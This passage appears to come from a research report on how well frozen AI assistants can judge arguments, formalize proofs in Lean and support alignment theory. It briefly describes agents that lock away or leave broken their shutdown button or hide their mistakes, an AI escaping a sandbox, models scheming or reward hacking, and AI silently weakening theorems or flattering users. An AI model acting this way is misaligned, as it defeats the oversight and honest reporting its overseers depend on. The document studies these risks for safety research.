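| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
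| Dead weight | Share of the critique that contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one problem | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | Quality of the critique, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 |

The model correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but still claimed that it contained hidden moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. Many attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" do have a hidden moral premise, so the critique resembles a good objection to other arguments. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes, but they say its cause is fairly typical: the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing a model some rated examples first made it reason more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures. Researchers could do the same with a frozen assistant.

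An assistant could make a similar mistake in the shutdown example. A critic might object that the repaired agent still prefers to keep running, because running earns it 10 points and shutting down earns it 2. That objection was right about the original agent but is wrong about the repaired one, which gets 8 extra points whenever someone presses the button. An assistant that recognised the objection without redoing the sum might endorse it.

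### Two ways to count mistakes

Cooper and colleagues mainly measure whether a model ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as an expert. For each pair of critiques, if the model favors the one the expert rated lower, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings. If the model ranks them equally, the penalty is half that difference. They average the penalties over all pairs.

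Suppose an expert rates three critiques of one position 0, 0.35 and 0.95. There are three pairs. A model that swaps the two weakest critiques gets one pair wrong, and its error is

0.35 / 3 ≈ 0.12.

If it swaps the two strongest instead, its error is

0.60 / 3 = 0.20.

The second mistake adds more to the error because it puts a mediocre objection above one that nearly refutes the position. Reversing the whole order gets every pair wrong and gives an error of (0.35 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.63. Guessing would give half that error on average.

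In the real dataset, guessing produces an error of only 0.173, because critiques of the same position often have similar ratings. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an error of 0.080, a little under half the error from guessing. The weakest models did no better than guessing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a later, smaller test. The samples differ, so this comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

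A model can rank critiques correctly and still badly misjudge how good each one is. Suppose it rates the same three critiques 0.5, 0.675 and 0.975. Its ranking error is zero, but a theorist who trusted these ratings would spend time answering a worthless objection.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a measure of the distance between the model's ratings and the expert's. Half of the weight goes to the overall rating and a fifth to the product of strength and centrality. Clarity and correctness get a tenth each, and the other two a twentieth each. For the Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, by 0.9 on the product and by 1 on correctness, so its error was

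0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

Its average over the whole dataset was 0.242, and GPT-5's was 0.211.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the score and the other two tests 20% each. Random guessing scores 0, and the highest possible score is 100.

For this purpose they score LMCA differently again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so this score also misses some errors in how high or low the ratings are. For example, if the experts' average ratings were 0, 0.35 and 0.95, a model that gave 0.5, 0.675 and 0.975 would score 100, because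 each of its ratings is exactly half the experts' rating plus 0.5.

The second test, ACCoRD, measures whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. Suppose one copy of a model says there is a 60% chance that a definition of shutdown is adequate. Another copy says there is a 70% chance that the definition is adequate and also works for agents that can rewrite their own goals. These answers can't both be right, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 such tests of 18 types, and the Index uses the 567 that people checked and approved.

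Inconsistent answers are a good reason not to trust a model on a topic, but passing a consistency test shows little. A model could pass the test in the last paragraph by giving every claim a probability of 50%, without thinking about shutdown at all.

The third test, DTBench, covers decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its questions concern situations where someone can predict the agent's choice, or where the agent deals with near copies of itself. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking both boxes gets you an extra thousand whatever the predictor did, but people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Philosophers still disagree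 about which choice is rational.

DTBench leaves that disagreement out of its scores. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked, and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Only the 407 count towards the Index, and guessing would get 40% of them right.

Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Index in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. They estimate that the ceiling is about 91. The experts' own ratings are noisy, so even a perfect judge would probably score only about 85 on LMCA, while perfect scores on the other two are possible:

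0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Decision theory accounts for almost none of the gap. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, and the top scores on that test are all close to the maximum. Opus 5 can have earned at most 20 of its points on DTBench, so at least 53.6 came from the other two tests, where roughly 71 points are realistically available. Models have nearly mastered DTBench, where an expert can prove an answer wrong, but they still differ noticeably from experts on the other two tests, where experts can rely only on judgement.

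Developers have released stronger models since August, so 73.6 is probably no longer the record. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. But the most capable model overall isn't always the best judge of arguments. Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the Index, even though the team used Opus 5's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused. Researchers choosing a model to keep through a halt would need to test separately how well it judges arguments.

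Anthropic collaborated on the Index, and an Anthropic model ranked first. The LMCA data is available only on request, which makes developers less likely to train a model on the ratings by accident.

### How far the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a high LMCA score could mean that a model has learned one person's taste. Cooper and colleagues tested this by having others rate some of the same critiques. Caspar Oesterheld had rated 209 of them by 2025, and they found that his ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, on the measure that gave 0.73 for the Aunt Dahlia mistake. GPT-5's ratings differed from hers by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

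In a more careful test, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more people rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Each person's ratings from before the discussion differed from the group's final average by between 0.08 and 0.13, while GPT-5's differed by 0.17. The comparison slightly favours the human raters because their own ratings went into the average.

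The raters resolved nearly all of their large disagreements, most of which came from reading a text differently or from different views of how much detail a critic must supply. They nearly agreed on the strength of one critique despite opposite views on its conclusion. This is decent evidence that people can judge arguments without first agreeing on the answer.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35, while three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The rating depends on how compelling one finds the example, and argument may not be able to settle that. Raters could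 disagree in the same way about the agent that leaves its shutdown button broken, since someone who found its behaviour acceptable would rate that objection low.

The four main raters are also colleagues. Cooper et al. concede that other raters might have produced different results, and people with similar training can share mistakes. Physicists of the 1870s, for example, might well have agreed that most objections to the luminiferous aether were weak. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would have scored high without helping anyone find the error. When a model's rating differs from the experts', the benchmark counts it as a mistake even if the model is right. LMCA can therefore show that an assistant judges arguments roughly as well as these experts do, but not that it judges them better.

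### Whether models respond to style

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also match the experts' ratings just by picking up on signs of who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the team's long critiques were almost always strong. The experts didn't see a critique's source while rating it, but they could often tell when a model had written it.

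*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a test of this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, using critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless and rated 0.1 or less. Before any extra training, Qwen gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 critiques written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. It seemed to favor the way models write, which is the opposite of the bias that would help its score.

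Part of the difference may come from how the team built the dataset. They chose many of the AI-written critiques because earlier AI judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly, so their flaws are harder to spot than those of ordinary bad critiques. LMCA may therefore underestimate how well models judge the objections a theorist would normally meet.

The researchers then trained the model on about 340 rated critiques. On the same test, it no longer scored any of the worthless critiques 0.9 or higher, whoever had written them. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not just memorized phrasing. It could still be using cues that rewording preserves, such as how specific a critique is.

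These results suggest that models can judge arguments better than they do by default, and that training on a few hundred expert ratings is enough to achieve much of that improvement. A strict freeze would forbid this training. Under looser rules, researchers could leave the main assistant's weights unchanged and train a small model like Qwen to screen its work.

Screening matters because an assistant can produce objections much faster than anyone can read them. Suppose a theorist asks for 50 objections to a definition and 45 of them are worthless. If the judge passes 29% of the worthless ones, as the untrained model did, the theorist will have to read about 13 of them, along with any good ones it passes. That is still much better than reading all 50. It would be worse for the judge to reject the one objection that refutes the definition, because the theorist would never see it.

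### Making arguments

The Index measures only how well models judge arguments that someone else has written. An assistant that ranks existing objections perfectly may still be unable to think of a new one. Wentworth and Lorell's complaint was about this kind of novelty, so a high LMCA score doesn't refute it.

Cooper and colleagues have a method for measuring how well models make arguments, and they hope to add it to the Index. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has several rated critiques. A second model rates the new critique, using the rubric and the existing critiques and ratings as a guide. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. The method keeps costs down because it needs no human expert for each new critique. However, a second model with the same blind spots as the first could overrate its work, and even models from different developers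 often make the same mistakes. The method also measures an objection's quality but not its originality, so a model could score well by restating a published one.

Cooper and colleagues found that, in the dataset's AI-written critiques, models occasionally seemed to make a correct point by accident and then wrote something that suggested they hadn't understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit such a critique deserved. It can still help a theorist who is looking for flaws in their own definition, since they can use the correct point and ignore the rest, but it is less useful to someone who relies on the assistant's whole explanation.

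There is also a little evidence on whether AI judgements help an expert. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the 52-critique test against those of the best AI judges, before seeing any other person's ratings. Her average distance from the group's final view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The team's impression was that most of the benefit came from looking again and relatively little from the AI ratings. But this was one expert working with the models of 2025, and nobody measured the two effects separately. The result suggests that any test of AI critique should compare it with giving the expert more time.

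Developers could also use a good judge to train models to write better arguments, by rewarding a model whenever the judge rates its critique highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this the natural next step, but predicts that reward hacking will be a major problem.

In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the LessWrong user williawa (2026) argues against trying to make models better at conceptual reasoning. Williawa thinks today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. Supporters of the work accept that it could encourage scheming but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that risk. If williawa is right, the model best suited to conceptual research would also be one of the riskier models to keep running during a halt.

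*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and had them assess philosophical answers without telling them who had written each one. The scholars increasingly recognised AI's formal competence, but they also narrowed what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see what the AI answers lacked, or they may have raised the standard whenever a model met it. The study had too few participants to show which. A written rubric like the one for LMCA at least keeps the standard the same from year to year.

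The *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a more direct test of original work. It invited essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. A committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Entrants could guide the models and choose which essays to submit, so a good winning essay would be evidence of what a person and a model can do together. Entrants also had to explain how they produced their essays, which may show how many of the ideas came from the model.

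## How far formalization and proof checking reach

Cooper and colleagues needed expert raters because no program can tell whether an objection is good. A proof assistant, by contrast, can check a proof mechanically, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This protects one part of theoretical alignment research from slop. How large that part is depends on what the proof assistant checks and who chooses the statement to prove.

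### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the recent AI proofs, is a programming language in which every object has a type. The number 7 has the type "natural number", and Lean rejects a program that uses a word where a number belongs. A theorem is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

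Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. A proof that 6 is even then consists of the number 3 and a check that 2 × 3 = 6. The proof of the theorem is a function. It takes a proof that a = 2k and a proof that b = 2m, and returns the number k + m with a check that

2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

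If the function returned k × m instead, the check would fail.

People and AI systems usually write short commands, which Lean expands into a full proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that proof against a fixed set of rules. Even a very unreliable AI can be used safely, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs whatever their source. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) says that the guarantee is absolute relative to this kernel, and that a chatbot's proof in ordinary language comes with no guarantee. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and anyone can check the same proof with a separately written kernel.

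The kernel checks only that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the author's definitions. If the author had mistakenly allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, but the theorem would still have a proof and the kernel would accept it.

### Four conditions for a good formal proof

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, set out four conditions that a Lean version of a theorem and its proof should meet.

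| Condition | What it requires | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The kernel accepts the formal text | Lean |
| Completeness | No placeholder stands in for a missing step | Lean |
| Faithfulness | The formal theorem states exactly what the original states | A person or an AI judge |
| Same argument | The formal proof follows the strategy of the original proof | A person or an AI judge |

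Completeness is a separate condition because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning but treats the step as proved, which is convenient during drafting. A program can easily search for these placeholders and for any extra axioms the user has assumed.

If a researcher only wants to know whether a theorem is true, any complete proof will do, even one that doesn't follow their own argument. If they want to know whether their own reasoning works, an AI can mislead them by silently repairing a bad step. They might then rely on that step again in a harder case, where no repair exists. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark on which such silent repairs were pervasive.

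Unfaithful statements can do more damage than failed proofs because they don't cause errors. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *FYAN* that later results can build on an altered theorem while the whole project still passes Lean's checks. Some alterations are harmless. If a theorem assumes 0 < x < 1 and the formal version leaves out the upper limit, the formal version is stronger, so a proof of it also proves the original. Adding an assumption or dropping part of the conclusion makes the theorem weaker, and the original could still be false even after the weaker version is proved. Weaker versions are also easier to prove, so an AI under pressure to finish is more likely to end up with one.

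### What AI can now prove

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, he released a short explanatory note and a Lean proof of reportedly about 17 million lines. Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Nobody has to read it, because Lean can check the proof, and the hypothesis itself is short and mathematicians have known for more than a century what it means.

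Another AI proof settled a 2008 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model.

AI can also translate known proofs into Lean. Jana and colleagues report that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem in eleven days, writing six billion tokens (pieces of words). Mathematicians supplied the formal statements it had to prove and stayed involved throughout. An expert review found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at writing definitions.

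Formalization can greatly reduce what people have to read. Zvi describes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* how the model first found the arguments for the ten results that OpenAI published in August and then formalized each one. The Italian software company noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that anyone who wants to check the translation into Lean can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. They must also check the definitions those statements use. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues more generally that formalization leaves people with the one job they can't hand over, making sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

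Checking that a formal statement captures the informal one can be difficult even for a famous problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force acting on the fluid, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one, even though mathematicians have worked with these equations since the nineteenth century. "Accepting shutdown" has no settled meaning, so it leaves far more room for such disputes.

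### Measured success on research mathematics

In tests of formalization, agents often write statements that Lean accepts but that don't match the meaning of the original. On ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples that Jana and colleagues cite, Lean accepted the best agent's statements in 61.8% of cases, but only 11.2% matched the original's meaning. Overly strict automatic comparisons may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Zhao and colleagues note that the comparison used on another benchmark can reject a correct statement because the statement defines its own types.

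Models formalize theorems much better with better tools around them. On the test set that Jana and colleagues built, the coding agent Claude Code faithfully formalized 41.9% of the theorems within four attempts. Adding their system, AIProver, raised this to 79.8%, and raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. AIProver includes a specially trained open model, which would have to be trained before a strict freeze began.

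Some systems can formalize whole papers. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one on two recent papers about four Erdős problems. Over three runs, the system proved all seven main theorems and their supporting results without gaps, 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial agent had failed on both papers after tens of hours. Before the system starts proving anything, a dedicated agent checks whether the formal target matches the paper's intended meaning. This agent can report problems but can't edit the text, and no agent judges its own work. People still specified the seven targets. Lean's library also covers the mathematics in these papers well, whereas a paper about shutdown would need new definitions of agents, buttons and incentives.

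*Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two formalization projects in which a person chose the theorem, set the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents wrote the Lean code. The projects took 10 and 35 days and cost about $6,300 and $15,000 in model use. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard also gives entrants formal statements that people have already reviewed, so it tests how well they can prove theorems but not whether they can state them. The best system there, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems by September 2026.

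Zhao and colleagues tested whether AI can catch formal statements that are unfaithful to their source, using 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled faithful. A model that compared each statement with its source missed 27 of the 150 unfaithful ones. The same model missed 19 when it had to match every assumption and conclusion one by one and ordinary code computed the verdict. This stricter check also flagged 39 of the 150 statements that the experts had called faithful, which looked like a high rate of false alarms.

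But a recheck of all 300 statements against a single criterion found that 56 of the 150 statements experts had labeled faithful were not. The published rates imply that 29 of the audit's 39 "false alarms" were real errors. By the corrected labels, the audit still missed 46 of 206 unfaithful statements, or 22%. Some of the 56 may have failed only because the new standard was stricter, but the result suggests that expert approval of a formal statement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

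Most proofs are never formalized in Lean, so researchers also use AI to check proofs written in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. In one case, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds without finding a mistake, and OSVerify then found one using an older model. OSVerify also checked 11 of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, about half of which were unverified, and found mistakes in all 11. The number theory case shows that a manuscript can contain a mistake even when several strong models find none. These examples don't show how often OSVerify misses errors, because the notes' author, who helped build it, chose them.

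### A flawless proof about shutdown

Suppose a theorist keeps the simplest definition, so that an agent is safe to shut down if it halts whenever someone presses the button. If time passes in steps, the formal version is

for every step t: Pressed(t) → Halted(t + 1).

A familiar example is an agent that locks the door to the room containing its shutdown button. To show that this agent is safe, a Lean proof must supply a function that turns any proof of "someone presses the button at step t" into a proof of "the agent halts at step t + 1". The locked door keeps anyone from pressing the button, so the function never receives a proof to convert, and Lean accepts it. Logicians call an if-then statement like this vacuously true because its condition is never met.

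This proof can meet all four of Jana and colleagues' conditions. It has no gaps, and the formal statement has exactly the same meaning as the English sentence. But the English sentence doesn't express what the theorist meant by "safe". An audit that compares the Lean statement with its source can't find this mistake, because the source already contains it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a fuller definition, based on earlier work by Soares and colleagues. The agent must shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent a shutdown, and have no incentive to bring one about. Any agents it builds must obey shutdown commands as well. One way to start making the ban on interference exact is to compare the agent with one that does nothing. Let p be the chance that someone presses the button on a given day, and q the chance if the agent had stayed idle. The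 repaired definition adds the requirement

p ≥ q.

If q is 50% and locking the door lowers p to 0, the agent now fails. An agent that frightens people into pressing the button still passes, because it raises p. Requiring p = q excludes that agent too.

The new definition also excludes good agents. Suppose that people would have a 50% chance of switching off an idle agent because it is useless. A competent agent does what they want, and the chance falls to 5%. Another agent does its job badly but hides its mistakes, and the chance also falls to 5%. People would want to allow the first and forbid the second, but a requirement that mentions only p and q can't distinguish them, because both numbers are the same for the two agents. A better definition would have to specify how an agent may influence the decision to switch it off, perhaps by requiring that people have accurate information about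 its work. The theorist would then have to define accurate information. An assistant might suggest questionable agents that satisfy each version of the definition, but someone has to decide which of them are unacceptable.

Some limits remain even with a good definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it is still safe. This check becomes possible if it covers only a fixed number of steps.

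A theorem's assumptions can hide as much as its definitions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down and keeping it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that it must escape to reach the button. An AI that became able to escape would press the button at once, which would warn people before anyone built something more dangerous. The paper offers an informal theorem that people would then never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof takes one sentence, and it needs four assumptions:

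- The designers of the sandbox have anticipated every dangerous capability.
- Capabilities don't jump so far that a dangerous AI arrives without an earlier warning.
- The AI really does pursue shutdown, and does so correctly.
- People stop building stronger AI once the button has been pressed.

Lean could check a formal version of this proof in moments, but it couldn't check any of the assumptions. Making sure an AI pursues the goal its designers chose is a large part of the alignment problem.

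### Alignment theorems that AI has proved

There are still few public examples of AI proving new results in alignment theory. The two clearest both began with a precise question that people had already asked.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell, the theorists who found AI assistants almost useless for novel work, study when two agents that make the same predictions but model the world differently can translate each other's concepts. They call the concepts that guarantee a translation natural latents. For example, if someone rolls a biased die 2,000 times, the bias captures everything that the first thousand rolls reveal about the second thousand, and an observer could estimate it well from either half. Some natural latents are exact functions of the data, and others involve chance. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever the random kind exists approximately, an exact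 function does nearly as well.

They offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem themselves. They then published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* also failed to prove the result, and guessed that an automated prover might solve the problem within a year or two. That guess was correct. In 2026 Lorell obtained a Lean proof after working with frontier models for about a month.

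The theorem limits the total error of the best exact function to at most a constant times the total error of the chancy latent. Lorell's first constant was 1,771. If the original error is 0.001 bits, this allows an error of 1.77 bits, which is more than the information in a coin toss. Other people, also using AI, soon brought the constant below 7, which allows less than 0.007 bits for the same original error. They also proved that the constant can't be as low as 2.

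Checking the statement took more care than checking the proof. One researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture by hand and derived it from Lorell's result, which is strong evidence that the theorem is the intended one. Another contributor used AI to extend the theorem to more variables and was satisfied after reading the formal statement, but later noticed that it covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. Lean had accepted the proof, and the contributor had to prove the stronger version separately.

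The proof turned a conjecture into a theorem but has not yet added much understanding. Lorell called it unfit for human readers and hoped that a simpler one would bring insight. A computer scientist describes a similar experience in *Even more on AI and math*. ChatGPT solved a problem he had posed in 2015, but he found its proof of more than seven pages so hard to follow that he wrote his own two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. In the natural latents case, one of the people who worked on the bound also doubted that the result mattered much to the wider research programme. AI did help a little in choosing which statement to prove. When a participant proposed a version he found more natural, someone else's copy of Claude produced a counterexample.

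The other result answers a question from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who studies programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence. She wants predictors that run fast and provably make few mistakes on any sequence with a short description. One kind of description copies earlier parts of the sequence. Another interleaves shorter sequences, taking one symbol from each in turn. Kosoy had a good predictor for copying and wanted one for interleaving. She proved that for a sequence of n symbols, the shortest description by copying is at most about n^(1/3) times as long as the shortest by interleaving, and asked whether this bound could be improved.

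Mayer (2026) finds in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* that the right exponent is 1/4. For a sequence of a trillion symbols, this lowers the guaranteed factor from about 45,000 to 2,000. More importantly, some sequences need a factor close to n^(1/4), so Kosoy can't get the guarantee she wanted for interleaving by showing that copying does almost as well, and would need another method.

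AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean version. Codex found the first upper bound with exponent 1/4, up to a logarithmic factor, and Claude Opus found the first matching lower bound. Agents from each company reviewed the other's work. Codex also audited the whole paper four times. Three of the audits turned up errors, which the agents corrected. Mayer decided which directions to pursue, asked for simpler proofs and a better exponent, and chose which proofs to keep. He also checked the Lean statements of the main results against the text. Kosoy did the core mathematics of her own paper, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), with minimal AI help, and AI wrote most of the later sections from her notes.

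Both projects relied on existing models and better ways of using them, so a freeze on training would not have prevented either. They are consistent with the narrower form of the sceptics' view, because people had posed both questions. Neither result shows whether natural latents or sequence predictors will help align an AI system.

### Where the mathematics meets people

Debate between AIs is another natural subject for automated proof, because researchers have turned much of it into exact mathematics. In the protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an AI called Alice defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones. Suppose the claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of them. Her opponent, Bob, picks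 a paper at random from those she listed as supporting the claim. His chance of picking a false one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice had said that only 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one could overturn it, and Bob's chance would be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

The debate then continues on the claim Bob picked until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge. With five levels and a chance of 1/4 at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim in each run. Catching it with 99% probability would take about 4,700 runs, which is many human judgements but far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement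 as a black box.

These proofs represent human judgement as a function that returns an answer to every simple question. If people systematically misjudge some of those questions, the protocol can return a wrong answer even when its rules are followed. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without training ever finding it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that honest debaters can still reveal information they should have kept private. An assistant could help prove theorems with weaker assumptions, but people would still have to compare those assumptions with real judges and real training. Resolution likewise expects its own theories to be simplified models, so an experiment could still add confidence after a formal proof.

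The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offers another precise target. It conjectures that if a circuit has a certain property so rare that a random circuit would almost never have it, then the circuit has some structure that explains why, and a reasonably short text can describe that structure. The centre wrote that its belief in its overall agenda rests partly on this conjecture, so a proof or counterexample would matter more to its work than most theorems would. Nobody seems to have published an AI proof of the conjecture, or a comparable AI result in decision theory.

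Researchers who work mostly on definitions are only beginning to test what AI can do for them. A new team at Resolution, which includes Demski, will study concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team joined partly to try to speed up its research with AI, and that he isn't sure how much this will help.

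## Whether people can check the output fast enough to gain time

AI will speed up a team like Gillen's only if checking an assistant's work takes much less time than doing it. Lean can check the steps of a formal proof, but people have to judge the definitions, objections and essays. Alignment researchers have argued for years about how much easier it is to recognise a good idea than to have one.

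### Recognising an idea and having one

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano was optimistic about checking. He wrote that, in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he listed computer science papers, physical theories, software and graphics chips. In theoretical computer science, he said, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new concept that they could never have come up with. He thought the same was true of philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas, but admitted that the evidence there is less objective and that other people's intuitions differ.

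Yudkowsky denies that people can reliably check alignment research. He asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI to give them good ones. In his example, a foundation runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about AI, and its judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them. A frozen assistant can't learn from those decisions, but the judges would get much the same result if they asked it for a hundred essays and kept their favourite.

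In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth thinks people who expect checking to be easier than generating have generalised from a biased sample. He traces their intuition to problems such as solving an equation or guessing a password. These belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

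Christiano replied that people who delegate work don't need to be able to judge every possible answer. If they get a program too obscure to check, they can ask for a clearer one. Wentworth objected that this fails when some process selects for answers that look clear but aren't. Christiano responded that a second AI could then point out the trick. A security hole in a large program is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Leike relies on the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but they can much more easily judge whether a reported bug is real.

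Wentworth doubts that people can always follow such a correction. He considers juries very unreliable, even though lawyers spend whole trials pointing out the flaws in each other's arguments. Another reader thought juries might be unreliable for other reasons. Wentworth also argues that most of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask. For example, a customer can see that a program works but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it.

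Other critics offer a counting argument. Suppose that 2^200 possible alignment proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and only 2^100 of those would work. The chance that a randomly chosen promising proposal works is then

2^100 / 2^200 = 2^-100,

which is practically zero. Christiano answers that this would count equally against proposals by people, who don't choose at random either. He accepts that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the reviewer reads quickly. But he thinks this soon reverses once well-informed critics have time to look for holes, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

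The two sides are partly arguing for different claims, which can both be true. Christiano's examples are good evidence that checking work can be easier than producing it, and Wentworth's are evidence that checking can still be too hard or too slow. A theorist deciding whether to use an assistant needs to know about both.

### What an assistant leaves out

A discussion under Carlsmith's essay includes an example of a limit on checking that would remain even if people judged every idea perfectly. One reader had found two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds, and concluded that the lower figure really measured how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the two experiments would only have confirmed both numbers, so somebody had to ask whether each experiment measured what the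 experimenters thought it did.

Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thinking, but said people could probably have tested the explanation if an AI had suggested it. The reader answered that people can only test what the AI brings up. If they ask whether a paper is missing a key idea, they can usually check an idea the AI names, but they can't confirm that nothing is missing if it says the paper looks good. The reader had already encountered this problem when a model responded to a confused theory with flattery and didn't mention the confusion.

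In the shutdown example, a reported flaw can be much faster to check than a report that there is none. Suppose a theorist asks an assistant what is wrong with the repaired definition, under which the agent gains nothing by blocking its off button. If the assistant objects that the agent would leave a broken button broken, the theorist can confirm this in a minute, because mending the button lowers the agent's score from 10 to 9.99. If the assistant finds no problem, the theorist still has to search for one, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid.

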